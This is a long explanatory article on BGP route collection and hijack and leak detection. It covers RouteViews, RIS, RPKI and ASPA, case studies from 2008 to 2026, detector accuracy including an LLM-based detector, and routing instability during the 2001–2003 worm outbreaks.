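The volume of data increases with each new contributor and each new prefix that existing contributors report. RouteViews' storage for tables and updates grew from 11.1 to 67 terabytes during 2025. Its engineers can predict table growth, but not when the next noisy router will appear. They are undecided about recording everything because they worry that "this noise will fill our disks".

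RIS and RouteViews both prioritize keeping their archives permanently, and they limit costs by being selective about contributors. RIPE NCC, which runs RIS, took down its public sign-up form when its 2024 budget tightened. RouteViews used to accept almost anyone, but now turns away hobby networks and prefers contributors that send a full table. It also declines a separate session with a network that can send only routes RouteViews already receives from the exchange's route server, a machine that passes on many members' routes.

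Alfroy and colleagues took the opposite approach with a prototype called GILL, which accepts as many feeds as it can get and discards most of the updates. GILL searches two days of past updates for ones that tend to appear together. If updates from one vantage point are enough to predict those from others for the same prefix, it keeps the first and discards the rest. On data from RIS and RouteViews, GILL could reconstruct 94% of the updates from about 16% of them. After it also compared prefixes that change together, it classed 93% of all updates as redundant. It still keeps every update from a set of especially distinctive vantage points, 178 in this case, for studies that need complete tables.

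In a simulation of 1,000 networks, complete data from 2% of them, slightly more than today's coverage, revealed 20% of the direct links. When half of the networks contributed, GILL kept 4.7% of the updates and revealed 61% of the links, while keeping every update would have revealed 85%. Discarding data therefore loses many links, but far fewer than having few contributors does.

However, that test evaluates GILL on uses its designers had in mind. Researchers also need archives to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, and they can't recover updates that a filter discarded. For this reason, the *Noisy routers* study recommends keeping full archives and letting each researcher remove the repetition they don't need. bgproutes.io, the platform that grew out of GILL, prioritizes coverage over permanent storage and focuses on current and recent routing, so it complements the older archives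 but doesn't replace them.

### Routes that a router did not choose

Even with more contributors, each one would still report only its chosen routes. Holterbach describes a network that buys service from two providers. Each provider sends the network about 1.4 million routes, enough to reach the whole Internet. Direct neighbours and an exchange's route server add about 200,000 more. The network's router holds about 3 million routes but would send a collector only 1.4 million of them over an ordinary BGP session.

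The BGP Monitoring Protocol (BMP) provides routes that an ordinary feed leaves out. A router that uses it can send a monitoring station a copy of the updates from each neighbour before applying its operator's filters or choosing between routes. The station then also receives backup routes and routes that the filters rejected. If a network's filters block a hijacked route, that route can still appear in the network's BMP feed, but not in its ordinary feed.

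At the time of Holterbach's presentation, bgproutes.io had about 39 BMP sessions with 19 networks. One of those networks, Edge-connect in South Africa, passes on the routes it receives from 465 neighbours. Most of these feeds are small because a direct neighbour normally offers only its own prefixes and those of its customers, but they include local links that big providers never learn about. A BMP feed also reveals more about the contributor's business, including who its neighbours are and what each one offers, so fewer operators may agree to provide one.

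RouteViews also uses BMP, but to carry data from its own collectors to its live stream, so it doesn't see the routes its contributors rejected. It doesn't accept Add-Path, a BGP extension that lets a router send several routes to the same prefix.

### Why networks contribute, and who pays

To contribute, a network needs little more than one extra BGP session on a router it already has. It must accept that everything it sends becomes public, as RIPE NCC's *RIS Peering Policy* makes clear. It gets no privileged access, because the data is free to everyone. Operators who use the data to solve their own problems have some reason to improve it, and each new feed lets other networks check whether their prefixes are reachable from the contributor's network.

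Nearly all operators leave it to others to contribute routes, perhaps partly through inattention. During 2025 RouteViews persuaded more than 50 existing contributors to start sending full tables, and 28 new networks that send full tables joined. Alfroy and colleagues suggest rewarding contributors, for example by forwarding them the updates that concern their own prefixes. Easier sign-up could attract more volunteers, including dishonest ones. The team knows of no platform that consistently verifies the routes it receives, so a contributor could send false ones.

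The US National Science Foundation funds RouteViews, alongside donors that in 2025 included Amazon, Google, Verisign and the Internet Society. Organisations that host RouteViews collectors pay for the machine and the connection. RIPE NCC funds RIS from its own budget, and exchanges such as LINX in London sponsor individual collectors. Holterbach's article *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms* lists a RIPE NCC fund, French public bodies, the National Science Foundation and Cisco as funders of the work behind bgproutes.io.

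This support may not last. Meyer once asked a meeting of network operators whether RouteViews should continue now that other sources existed, and what would happen to its historical data if it closed. Isolario, another public platform, is no longer maintained.

The archives are open, so people have built on them without asking permission. By 2024 researchers had used RouteViews data in over 1,000 papers, according to RouteViews (2024), and the worm containment simulations described earlier took their map of networks from it. CAIDA uses the data to rank networks by the number of customers they reach. Commercial monitoring services such as Kentik and Catchpoint also rely on it, and the free program BGPalerter reads the live RIS feed and warns operators of suspicious routes. Operators can use these tools to check their own prefixes even if their networks have never contributed a route.

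Alfroy and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 11 papers that had used only part of the data from public route collectors. Seven of the eight who replied found the data demanding to process, and six of the seven who had left out some vantage points would have used more if they had had the time and resources. Finding one network's routes can require downloading more than a thousand compressed files. RouteViews and bgproutes.io now offer interfaces that return only the routes a user asks for.

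## Finding hijacks and route leaks in collected routes

BGPalerter and similar programs compare each new route with the routes that networks normally announce. A collector's archive supplies the normal routes, and its live feed or update files supply the new ones.

### The procedure

Detection programs differ in their details, but most of them do roughly the following:

1. Build a baseline from past routes. For each prefix, list the networks that have originated it. Also list every link, meaning every pair of networks that have appeared next to each other in a path.
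2. Read each new announcement and extract its prefix, origin and path.
3. Flag the announcement if the origin is new for that prefix, if the prefix is a new, smaller block inside a known one, or if the path contains a new link or breaks the rules that networks normally follow.
4. Look up the prefix and origin in registers where address holders record which networks may announce their blocks.
5. Count the vantage points that report the route.
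6. Raise an alert if the evidence passes a threshold.

In the earlier example, AS64500 holds 192.0.2.0/24. If AS64509 starts announcing that prefix as its own, the origin is new. If AS64509 instead announces a path that ends in 64509 64500, the origin is correct, but the link between the two networks may be new. An outsider can't tell from the route alone whether AS64509 has become a provider of AS64500 or has invented the link to attract traffic, which researchers call a forged-origin hijack.

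The baseline is hard to maintain because BGP doesn't distinguish a link that has closed permanently from one that is idle. Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* that designers have to choose more or less arbitrarily how long to keep old links. A short history causes false alarms when a backup link comes into use, while a long one includes links that no longer exist. DFOH, a system for finding forged-origin hijacks, keeps about 300 days of history.

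A route that reaches hundreds of vantage points probably diverts more traffic than one that reaches two, and it is less likely to be one router's error. But a high threshold in the last step also excludes small or local hijacks.

### The YouTube hijack, minute by minute

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) tried to block YouTube. The site used three addresses, 208.65.153.238, 208.65.153.251 and 208.65.153.253. Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 that contained all three, and one of its providers, PCCW Global (AS3491), passed the route to the rest of the Internet. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs the event from RIS data.

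YouTube (AS36561) was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, which covered 256 of them. No network had been announcing that /24, so every router that accepted it had a more specific route than YouTube's and sent traffic for those addresses towards Pakistan. The routes to YouTube's /22 hardly changed during the hijack, so someone watching only that prefix would have found nothing wrong.

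| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom starts announcing 208.65.153.0/24 |
| 18:49 | The route reaches its widest spread among RIS contributors |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces two halves of it, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 |
| 20:51 | AS17557 starts to appear an extra time in the path, which makes the path longer |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated |

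From 20:07 the two /24 announcements were equally specific, and path length decided which one many networks used. RIPE NCC's own network, AS3333, had been using two paths to Pakistan Telecom. The shorter one, 3333 12859 3491 17557, was the same length as the path to YouTube, 3333 3356 3549 36561. The network switched to YouTube's route at 20:52, just after the extra AS number lengthened the path to Pakistan Telecom.

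The two /25 routes should have overridden the /24 everywhere, but they reached only 21 RIS contributors, while the /22 reached 112. Many operators reject prefixes longer than /24 to limit the size of their routing tables. An owner can therefore usually override the hijack of a /22 or /23 by announcing smaller blocks, but not the hijack of a /24.

A detector following the steps above would have flagged the /24 at 18:47 for both its size and its origin, and the count of vantage points would have peaked two minutes later. YouTube first responded 78 minutes after that. RIPE NCC cautions that its data show routes, not traffic, so they can't show how many sites lost access to YouTube.

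### The rule for legitimate paths

Leaked routes usually have the correct origin, so detecting them depends on the path. Detectors check the path against a general form of the commercial policy described earlier, under which a network avoids carrying traffic without payment. A network should pass routes learned from a provider, or from a peer (a network with which it exchanges traffic free of charge), only to its customers, but it may pass routes learned from its customers to everyone.

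If every network obeys this rule, each path starts at the origin, climbs from customer to provider for any number of steps, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. Researchers call such a path valley-free because it never climbs again after crossing or descending.

To apply the test, a researcher needs to know which network is whose customer, and operators rarely publish this. Researchers infer it from collected paths by assuming that most paths obey the rule. Suppose A and B are Tier 1 networks, which connect to each other as peers. If a route passes from A to B and then to C, C must be a customer of B, because a route that has crossed a link between peers can only go on to customers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, used a CAIDA data set from March 2025 that assigns relationships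 to 709,737 links among 77,600 networks. Some of these inferences will be wrong, and some networks have unusual agreements, so a path with a valley is good evidence of a leak but not proof.

### The Verizon leak of June 2019

On 24 June 2019, a route leak diverted traffic for about 2,400 networks. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, was among the worst affected. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019), Cloudflare's account of the event, uses public data from RIPE NCC at every step.

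The leak began with a BGP optimizer, a product that splits the prefixes a network has received into smaller ones so the network can steer its own outgoing traffic more precisely. DQE Communications (AS33154), a provider in Pennsylvania, used one, and the smaller routes reached Allegheny Technologies (AS396531). Allegheny passed them to Verizon (AS701), which accepted them and spread them further. Routers preferred the leaked routes because they were more specific than the real ones.

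A typical leaked path was 701 396531 33154 3356 13335. Reading from the origin on the right, the route goes up from Cloudflare (AS13335) to its provider, Level 3 (AS3356). Level 3 is a Tier 1 network with no providers, so the next step, to DQE (AS33154), must go to a peer or a customer. Under the rule, every later step must then go to a customer. But the last step goes from Allegheny (AS396531) to Verizon (AS701), which is also a Tier 1 network with no providers and so cannot be Allegheny's customer. The path breaks the rule whatever the relationship between DQE and Allegheny, which Levy did not know.

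Telia, NTT and AT&T used a simpler version of this argument. They reject any route from one Tier 1 network whose path contains another Tier 1 further along, and none of the three appears among the networks that spread the leak.

Levy downloaded a day of RIPE NCC data on Cloudflare's routes. Of its 691,318 updates, 204,568 included Verizon and Allegheny side by side. These covered 101 prefixes, and the first leaked route appeared at 10:34:25 UTC and the last at 12:38:54. RIPE NCC had no direct feed from Verizon, so the leak may have affected more prefixes. The data took 8 to 12 hours to appear in the service Levy used, so the same commands could not have raised an alarm during the event.

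### Signed records of who may announce what

Step 4 of the procedure depends on registers. Operators have long described their routes in databases called Internet Routing Registries, but the entries are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is more reliable because address holders sign its records cryptographically. Holders use one of these records, the Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), to state which network may originate a prefix and the longest prefix that network may announce within it.

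A router that performs route origin validation compares each announcement with these records. There are three possible results:

- **Valid:** a ROA covers the prefix and matches both the origin and the length.
- **Invalid:** at least one ROA covers the prefix, but none matches.
- **Not found:** no ROA covers the prefix.

Routers that perform the check usually drop invalid routes and accept the rest. A detector can run the same check on collected routes.

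Many of the routes in the 2019 leak were invalid because their prefixes were longer than the signed maximum. Cloudflare had signed 104.26.0.0/20 with a maximum length of /20, so the leaked 104.26.0.0/21 failed the check even though it named Cloudflare as the origin. AT&T was already dropping invalid routes from its peers, which gave it a second defence.

There were 344,209 ROAs at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier (Snijders, 2026, *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*). They covered 1.82 billion IPv4 addresses, about 42% of all possible ones. Coverage is higher when measured by routed prefixes, at 57.1% in March 2025 according to Chen and colleagues.

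Far fewer networks check the records than publish them, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones check them. Earlier counts of the networks that do ranged from several hundred to over 3,000. Chen and colleagues combined three sources and counted 7,275 networks, about 9% of the total, that at least one source listed as filtering invalid routes. Where a source gave a filtering rate, they counted only networks that filtered at least 80% of invalid routes.

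### Hijacks that keep the right origin

Origin validation doesn't stop a hijacker who announces a route with the right origin and a permitted prefix length. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, the prefix 162.55.80.0/24 appeared in the global routing table with a path ending in 6204 62390 24940, as described in Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*. AS24940 is Hetzner, a German hosting company that announces the surrounding 162.55.0.0/16. The route probably came from the hosting company NexonHost (AS62390), through a compromise or a customer who exploited gaps in its security. Hetzner's ROA allowed any length from /16 to /24, so the hijacked route passed origin validation.

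The addresses belonged to Softaculous servers, including the one that distributes updates for Virtualizor, its program for managing virtual machines. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) says that the attacker obtained a genuine security certificate for the company's domains because the certificate authority's automated check of who controlled them followed the hijacked route. The attacker then delivered a malicious update to a small number of installations. The company can't list them because their requests went to the attacker's server and never reached its own logs, but it could reconstruct the routing minute by minute from public data.

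According to Teramont, all 368 RIS contributors in the analysis carried the route at some point, and a median of 266 carried it during the main waves of the hijack. A detector could have flagged the new /24 inside Hetzner's /16 and probably a new link between NexonHost and Hetzner, but an origin check would not have raised an alarm.

A longer campaign used both kinds of hijack in turn. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes how two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, announced 13 /24 blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom between 10 June and 7 July. None of the blocks had a ROA, so origin validation returned "not found". From 19 July to 14 October, AS402425 instead appeared in the middle of paths to prefixes that the Chinese companies themselves originated. One of these paths was 852 41095 402425 4837, where AS4837 is China Unicom.

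The analyst first searched only for routes originated by the two networks and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. Searching for either network anywhere in the path revealed the later activity, which was much larger. The first day involved six prefixes with about 1.44 million addresses, and a snapshot from 1 August contained 1,294 affected prefixes. These figures are minimums because the analyst used only one snapshot a day from a single collector for this phase.

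The table compares the evidence available in each case.

| Incident | New origin | New, smaller prefix | Evidence in the path | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | Yes | Yes | None needed | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Verizon leak, 2019 | No | Yes | A valley | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Chinese providers, June to July 2026 | Yes | Yes | None needed | Bursts, median 5.5 minutes |
| Chinese providers, July to October 2026 | No | No | Invented link | Nearly three months |
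| Softaculous, August 2026 | No | Yes | Invented link | 33 hours |

### Signed records of providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) extends RPKI's checks from a route's origin to its path. A network signs a list of its providers, and other networks can compare the list with the paths they receive. The check is simplest for a route that arrives from a customer. A customer should pass on only its own routes and its customers' routes, so, starting from the origin, each network on the path should be a customer of the next. If any network has published a list that omits the next one, the route is invalid. If a network has published no list, the link from it to the next network remains unverified.

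If Level 3 had signed a statement that it had no providers, Verizon could have used that one record to reject the path 396531 33154 3356 13335 in the 2019 leak, because the path implies that DQE is Level 3's provider. Likewise, if Hetzner had published a list of providers without NexonHost on it, NexonHost's own transit provider, Zet.net (AS6204), could have rejected the Softaculous route. Verizon and Zet.net would also have had to check the routes they received from their customers against these records.

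Few networks could do any of this in 2026. The number of networks with a published provider list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, about 0.5% of all networks by Snijders's estimate. RIPE NCC made the lists readily available to its members in 2025, and ARIN, the North American registry, followed in January 2026. The technical standard was still a draft that month, and Snijders thought it might appear late in the year. Equipment makers were working to support it.

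Detectors can use the records before routers do. APNIC reports that the collection platform bgproutes.io now marks every route it collects with the results of the origin check and the ASPA check, and users can search for routes that fail either one. A route can also fail because a network's list is outdated.

### Detection by the owner and by outsiders

Hijacks are easiest to detect for the owner of a prefix, because it knows which networks may originate the prefix, which smaller blocks it announces and who its providers are. YouTube could have detected its 2008 hijack with a single rule that only AS36561 may originate routes within 208.65.152.0/22. Some systems for owners also use private data. ARTEMIS, for example, compares public collector data with the routes held by participating networks' own routers.

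But an owner's detector covers only the prefixes on its list, and many owners don't run one. LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described a hijack that came to light in 2025 because a user's emails never reached the recipient, although the mail server had accepted them.

Third-party services such as Cloudflare Radar watch every prefix, including those whose owners don't monitor them, but they have to infer which announcements are legitimate. An owner may lease a block to another company, or hire a firm that announces its prefixes to filter out attack traffic, and both can look like hijacks from outside.

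Chen and colleagues searched daily RouteViews tables for two months from January 2025 and kept only cases in which the suspicious origin conflicted with RPKI, the routing registries and the registries' ownership records. They counted 1,394 potential incidents day by day, or 110 after removing repeats. Of those, 43 looked risky and 67 showed signs of ordinary but careless engineering, such as leasing addresses without updating the records. So about 60% of the cases that conflicted with all three sources were probably not attacks.

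### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers have had few confirmed incidents to test detectors on. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security*, found that earlier studies each used at most 18 real incidents. They used language models to extract 244 candidate hijacks and leaks from the archives of 13 mailing lists for network operators. Two experts checked each candidate against the discussion and confirmed 232.

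They then tested BEAM, a leading detector. It uses inferred business relationships to describe each network's role in the Internet as a set of numbers. When a route changes, BEAM calculates how much the roles along the new path differ from those along the old one, and flags the change if the difference exceeds a threshold derived from recent traffic, such as the previous hour's. BEAM got 57.7% of the events and 36.7% of the BGP messages right. General-purpose language models got between 36% and 56% of the events right.

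The team's own detector, RouteLLM, got 87.1% of events and 94.7% of messages right. It is a small language model that the team trained on business relationships and labelled incidents, and it looks up who held each prefix at the time of the event. Some of its advantage may come from training on incidents like those in the test. The benchmark also contains only incidents that an operator noticed and wrote about, so the scores are weak evidence of how well RouteLLM would detect hijacks that nobody noticed.

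A detector with 94.7% accuracy mislabels about one message in 19, and because hijacks are rare, most of its alerts can be false. If a detector examined 1,000 unusual changes a day, two of them hijacks, and correctly judged 95% of the hijacks and 95% of the harmless changes, it would catch both hijacks on most days. It would also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alert in 26 would be real. Operators at several Internet providers told Liu and colleagues that the overwhelming majority of automated alerts need manual review and often require no action.

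The delay before an alert depends mostly on the data source. A live feed can deliver a route soon after it reaches a contributor, as the two-minute spread of the YouTube hijack suggests. A program that reads archived update files must also wait for each file to close, which can take 15 minutes at RouteViews. In the first phase of the Chinese campaign, the median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes, so many had probably ended before the RouteViews file recording them could be read.

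Full routing tables are worse than update files for finding short hijacks and leaks, because RIS saves a table only every eight hours. A single 5.5-minute announcement has about a 1% chance of appearing in one. BGPKIT replayed update files for 12 days and sampled the routes hourly on the other days. The hourly samples revealed 14 days of activity that the eight-hourly tables had missed.

### Hijacks that no collector records

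A detector can't flag a route that never reaches a vantage point. Only about 1.2% of networks feed RIS or RouteViews, and Alfroy and colleagues estimated by simulation that 24% of forged-origin hijacks would go unrecorded as a result. Their simulated Internet had only 6,000 networks, so the true figure could be quite different.

That estimate concerns hijackers who make no effort to hide. In simulations in *Oscilloscope* (2023), 14% of hijacks by such attackers reached none of 320 monitors, and the share fell below 1% with five times as many monitors. When the simulated attackers tried to avoid the monitors, 31% of hijacks stayed invisible, and the largest of these affected thousands of networks even with five times as many monitors. Birge-Lee, Apostolaki and Rexford, in *Global BGP Attacks that Evade Route Monitoring*, developed an attack that escaped every monitoring system they tested.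 Giaconia and colleagues showed that attackers can also mislead detectors that learn what is normal from public data, because anyone who runs a network can add to those data.

Giaconia and colleagues simulated private feeds from 1,000 randomly chosen networks and found that they exposed fewer than 3% of false links. Even the best possible choice of 1,000 networks exposed only a little over 20%.

Origin validation can hide a hijack from a network whose traffic is affected. SEACOM (AS37100), a network in Chen and colleagues' study, drops invalid routes. Its routing table correctly contained 203.127.0.0/16, which SingNet legitimately announces, but not the unauthorised 203.127.225.0/24 inside it. But SEACOM sent its traffic for addresses in the /24 through Telecom Italia Sparkle (AS6762), which had accepted the unauthorised route, so the packets went to the wrong network.

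A researcher has to compare tables from several vantage points to find such cases. More than 40% of the 110 incidents were visible from only one vantage point, so a detector that required two to agree would have missed them. When Chen and colleagues removed 20 vantage points at random from the set that observed the incidents, they lost 22% of the incidents on average and 55% in the worst case.

Partial validation still does more good than harm in the team's model of the whole Internet. A hijacker announcing a smaller block would succeed against a randomly chosen network about 99% of the time if nobody validated origins, and 56% of the time with the networks that validated in 2025. The 56% consists of 42% in which the affected network had the false route in its own table and 14% in which it did not.

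### Who can stop a hijack

Collector operators can't remove a bad route. The owner of the addresses can announce smaller blocks, as YouTube did, but this rarely works if the hijacker has announced a /24. Otherwise the owner has to persuade someone closer to the source to act, ideally the hijacker's provider. If the provider stops passing on the route, it disappears from every network that learned it through that provider. PCCW Global ended the YouTube hijack this way. In the 2019 leak, DQE worked with Cloudflare to stop sending the routes to Allegheny, according to Plushcap's summary of Cloudflare's first post on the leak.

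The same provider could usually have blocked the route. A CircleID analysis of the YouTube hijack argued that a provider should limit the announcements it accepts from each customer. Verizon could have done so in 2019, because the routing registries listed the networks that DQE expected to announce, and Levy found that Cloudflare was not among them.

But strict filters can also block the owner's repair. In *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, a message to other operators, Ulevitch (2008) wrote that YouTube's peers seemed to have accepted its emergency /24, but its paid transit providers had not. He blamed filters that allowed only particular prefix sizes. An owner can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance with its providers that they will accept smaller blocks within its prefixes.

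Companies can also limit the damage from a hijack before the routing is corrected. According to Teramont, Virtualizor's update program didn't cryptographically verify the packages it downloaded. If it had required a signature that only Softaculous could produce, the attacker could have interrupted updates for 33 hours but could not have installed malicious ones.

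## Routing instability during worm outbreaks, and errors made by the instruments

A hijack changes the routes to particular prefixes. During the worm outbreaks of 2001 and 2003, route collectors recorded changes in the routes to thousands of prefixes at once, although none of the worms attacked routers. Researchers call this routing instability, and they disagreed about how much of it was real.

Researchers usually measure instability by the number of updates a collector receives per minute or hour. They count withdrawals separately, because only a withdrawal means that a contributor has lost its route. They also count the prefixes involved, since 1,000 updates could all come from one unstable prefix or be spread across 1,000 prefixes, and they measure how long the update rate takes to return to normal.

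### How one fault becomes many updates

Suppose AS64500 reaches the Internet only through AS64501, and a distant network has learned routes to AS64500 from three neighbours, A, B and C, and uses the one through A. When the link between AS64500 and AS64501 fails, all three routes are dead, but the distant network learns this one neighbour at a time. A withdraws its route, so the network switches to B and announces the new path. B withdraws its route, so the network switches to C and announces again. When C also withdraws its route, the network has no route left and sends a withdrawal.

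A collector fed by this network receives three messages about one failure. If AS64500 had 30 prefixes and 40 contributors each sent three messages per prefix, the collector would receive 3,600. A link that fails and recovers every few minutes produces a similar burst each time.

### How a worm can disturb routing

BGP neighbours send each other short keepalive messages, by default every 60 seconds. If infected machines fill the link between two routers with traffic, the keepalives can get lost, and after 180 seconds without one the session closes. Both routers then notify other networks that they have lost the session's routes. When the session reopens, each router sends the other its whole routing table again.

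A worm can also exhaust the routers themselves. In the main study of Slammer, Moore and colleagues explained that infected machines sent a large volume of traffic in many small packets to many new destinations. They believed this combination caused most of the equipment failures by using up processor time or memory.

### The surge of September 2001

In September 2001, James Cowie, Andy Ogielski, B. Premore and Y. Yuan of the company Renesys published an analysis of collector data from two worm outbreaks. *Network Resilience*, by Coffman, Ge and colleagues, quotes its main findings. On 19 July, the day of the main Code Red outbreak, the rate of announcements rose eightfold over about eight hours. (The analysis called the worm Code Red II, which did not appear until August.) On 18 September, when Nimda began to spread, the rate at the RIS collector in Amsterdam rose from 400 a minute to 10,000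 in about two hours, with bursts above 200,000. The rate did not return to its earlier level until 24 September.

Cowie's group proposed that the worms were crashing routers. Routers of the time kept recently used destinations in a cache. Most of a worm's random targets weren't in it, so the router had to look up each one and often send an error message. If the extra work crashed the router, its neighbours withdrew its routes. When it restarted, they had to send it their full tables, and it then sent them its own. This could overload the neighbours too.

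Cowie (2001) told a mailing list for network operators that power cuts and train wrecks had surprisingly little sustained effect on routing, but that "the worms win hands down". He asked the operators for supporting data.

Coffman and colleagues examined whether such a chain of crashes could sustain itself. In their model, N routers are all connected to one another and D of them are down. Each working router restores k_s routers per unit of time, and each router that is down crashes any given working one at rate k_l. Then

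dD/dt = (N − D)(k_l D − k_s).

If D is above k_s/k_l, crashes spread until every router has failed. If D is below it, all the crashed routers recover. With a ratio of 20, the network recovers from 19 crashed routers but not from 21. The threshold doesn't depend on N, so a group with fewer routers than the threshold can't collapse this way. The model shows that a cascade is possible, but Coffman and colleagues assumed the rates instead of measuring them on real routers.

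Laboratory tests gave the idea some support. Chang, Govindan and Heidemann loaded three commercial routers with very large routing tables. In some, the table repeatedly grew and shrank, which could have set off a cascade, and others didn't recover until an operator intervened. These tests show that routers can fail under heavy load, but not that worms made them fail in 2001.

### What the September count contained

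Wang, Pei and colleagues (2002), in *Observation and Analysis of BGP Behavior Under Stress*, examined the same Amsterdam collector's data for 10 to 30 September. The collector had 12 contributors in the United States, Europe and Japan. Cowie's group had looked at the total rate, but Wang and colleagues compared each message with the same contributor's earlier messages about that prefix and sorted the updates by type. They also looked for session resets between the collector and a contributor, because after a reset the contributor sends its whole table again even if none of its routes has changed.

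On 18 September the collector received 6.67 million updates:

| Type of update | Share |
|---|---|
| Table re-sent after a session with the collector reset | 40.2% |
| Announcement replacing an existing route | 37.6% |
| Announcement where the contributor previously had no route | 8.9% |
| Withdrawal | 8.3% |
| Exact repeat of the previous announcement | 5% |

The monitoring itself therefore caused the largest category of updates. Thirty session resets, all between 14:20 and 16:40, added about 2.7 million updates, or 90,000 each on average. Two or three contributors re-sending their tables in the same minute could account for a burst of 200,000 updates. Between 14:00 and 15:00 the collector received 1.5 million updates. Only 303,100 remained after Wang and colleagues removed the re-sent tables, so the resets produced about 80% of the updates in that hour.

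Wang and colleagues concluded that the worm had disrupted the contributors' sessions with the collector, which were multi-hop, meaning that they passed through other routers along the way. Networks that exchange traffic usually connect their routers directly, so their sessions were less exposed to congestion elsewhere. The failures at the collector were therefore not a reliable measure of how often ordinary sessions failed.

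A substantial surge remained after the correction. The table gives hourly counts first without the re-sent routing tables, and then also without repeats and announcements that left the AS path unchanged.

| Hour | Re-sent tables removed | Repeats and same-path updates also removed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September, 12:00 to 13:00 | 50,700 | 40,400 |
| 18 September, 14:00 to 15:00 | 303,100 | 226,700 |
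| 18 September, 15:00 to 16:00 | 540,600 | 431,500 |
| 25 September, 06:00 to 07:00 | 1,100,000 | 702,100 |

In both columns, the worst hour of the outbreak had nearly 11 times as many updates as the hour starting at noon. But the count was even higher a week later, after what Cowie describes as a return to the normal rate, so a surge this large can happen without a new worm.

The real changes were also concentrated. In AT&T's feed, only 14.4% of prefixes changed path on 18 September, and about 2,500 very unstable prefixes accounted for more than 60% of the path changes. One spike in the feed from the Dutch network SURFnet probably came from a brief drop in a single session between SURFnet and a neighbour, which made many routes switch and then switch back. Wang and colleagues concluded that the worm may have seriously affected a small group of networks, and that BGP carried updates about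 their lost and recovered connections around the world.

Later accounts simplified this result. *Identifying BGP routing table transfers* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) attributes most of the surge to re-sent tables, which is true of the peak hour but not of the whole day. In *Internet Worms and Global Routing Instabilities* (2002), Cowie's group kept to its explanation, citing large simulations in which router failures produced the kind of instability observed. The match with the simulations is weaker evidence if the observed instability includes the re-sent tables. Wang and colleagues' correction doesn't cover the July surge, because their data began on 10 September.

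### Slammer's effect on routing

Less than a day after Slammer's release in January 2003, Griffin (2003) shared plots in *Level3 routing issues?* of seven Internet providers' routing tables, made from RouteViews data. Dave (2003), who ran a route monitor at MIT, noted that the plots showed a significant fall in the number of routes, while his own monitor received many more updates than usual. He suggested the extra updates were probably the withdrawals that removed those routes.

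Cowie replied that the MIT plot looked like a "little Nimda". Randy Bush, one of Wang's co-authors, objected that the two events had quite different causes and effects. Dave added that his plot for Nimda probably contained extra session resets, because in 2001 his monitor was across the street from MIT's border router, in a laboratory that lost its connection more often than the rest of the campus.

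Lad, Zhao and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack*, repeated the analysis on eight days of RouteViews updates after removing the monitoring errors. The surge still appeared in every contributor's feed. Withdrawals also rose sharply, which suggests that parts of the Internet really had lost their connections.

Much of the instability started at the edges of the Internet. AS18296, a South Korean university, announced only about 30 of the roughly 120,000 prefixes in a typical table. On the day of the worm, RouteViews received an average of over 4,500 updates for each one, compared with 47 the day before. In one sequence that shows how the updates accumulated, AT&T withdrew its route to the university, announced a new one 30 seconds later, changed to a different path after 141 seconds, withdrew that after 167 seconds and announced the first path again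 after 281 seconds.

The fault was probably in the university's network or its connection to its provider, AS9318. The university had about 14% of the prefixes that depended on AS9318 but produced 82% of the updates involving that provider.

The other network that Lad and colleagues singled out, AS568, belonged to the US Department of Defense. Many of its updates left the AS path unchanged. Nearly all of those reported a change in the field that identifies which router combined several smaller prefixes into one, which gave distant networks no new path to use. Together, the two networks announced less than 0.25% of all prefixes but accounted for over 6% of the updates. They are examples of how a local fault spreads, but most updates came from other networks.

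BGP's defence against this is called route flap damping. A router adds to a route's penalty each time the route changes, and ignores the route once the penalty passes a threshold. With the default settings on Cisco's routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and the threshold is 2,000. The penalty halves every 15 minutes, and the router accepts the route again once the penalty falls below 750. Lad and colleagues calculated that the university's route should have reached more than 3,000 points on AT&T's link with AS701, but AT&T kept passing on the changes. They inferred that damping was probably not running there.

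In their simulations, damping at every network greatly reduced the number of updates, but routes took much longer to settle. A penalty of 3,000 takes half an hour to fall to 750, and the router ignores the route during that time, even if someone has already repaired the link. Damping at only some networks had a limited effect and could make matters worse.

### Whether an update surge means trouble for users

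A count of BGP updates doesn't measure whether traffic is getting through. RIPE NCC also ran dedicated machines that sent test packets to one another, so it could check this separately. *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Impact on Internet Performance* (Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2003) compares the two kinds of measurement. BGP activity rose by a factor of 30 to 60 when Slammer began, but of about 2,350 paths between 49 test machines, only 922, or 40%, had significantly longer delays or more losses than before. A fifth of the machines accounted for 86% of the affected paths, so most of the trouble was at or near particular sites.

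The worst delays and losses were over by about 10:00 UTC, and little trace remained after 14:00, but BGP activity subsided very slowly.

Roughan, Li and colleagues (2006) extended the comparison to Code Red and Nimda in *Is BGP Update Storm a Sign of Trouble*. For each path, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the delay on days outside the outbreaks. They then expressed each measurement as a number of standard deviations from that mean and averaged the results over all paths. They treated the update counts similarly, to compare them with the delays on one scale.

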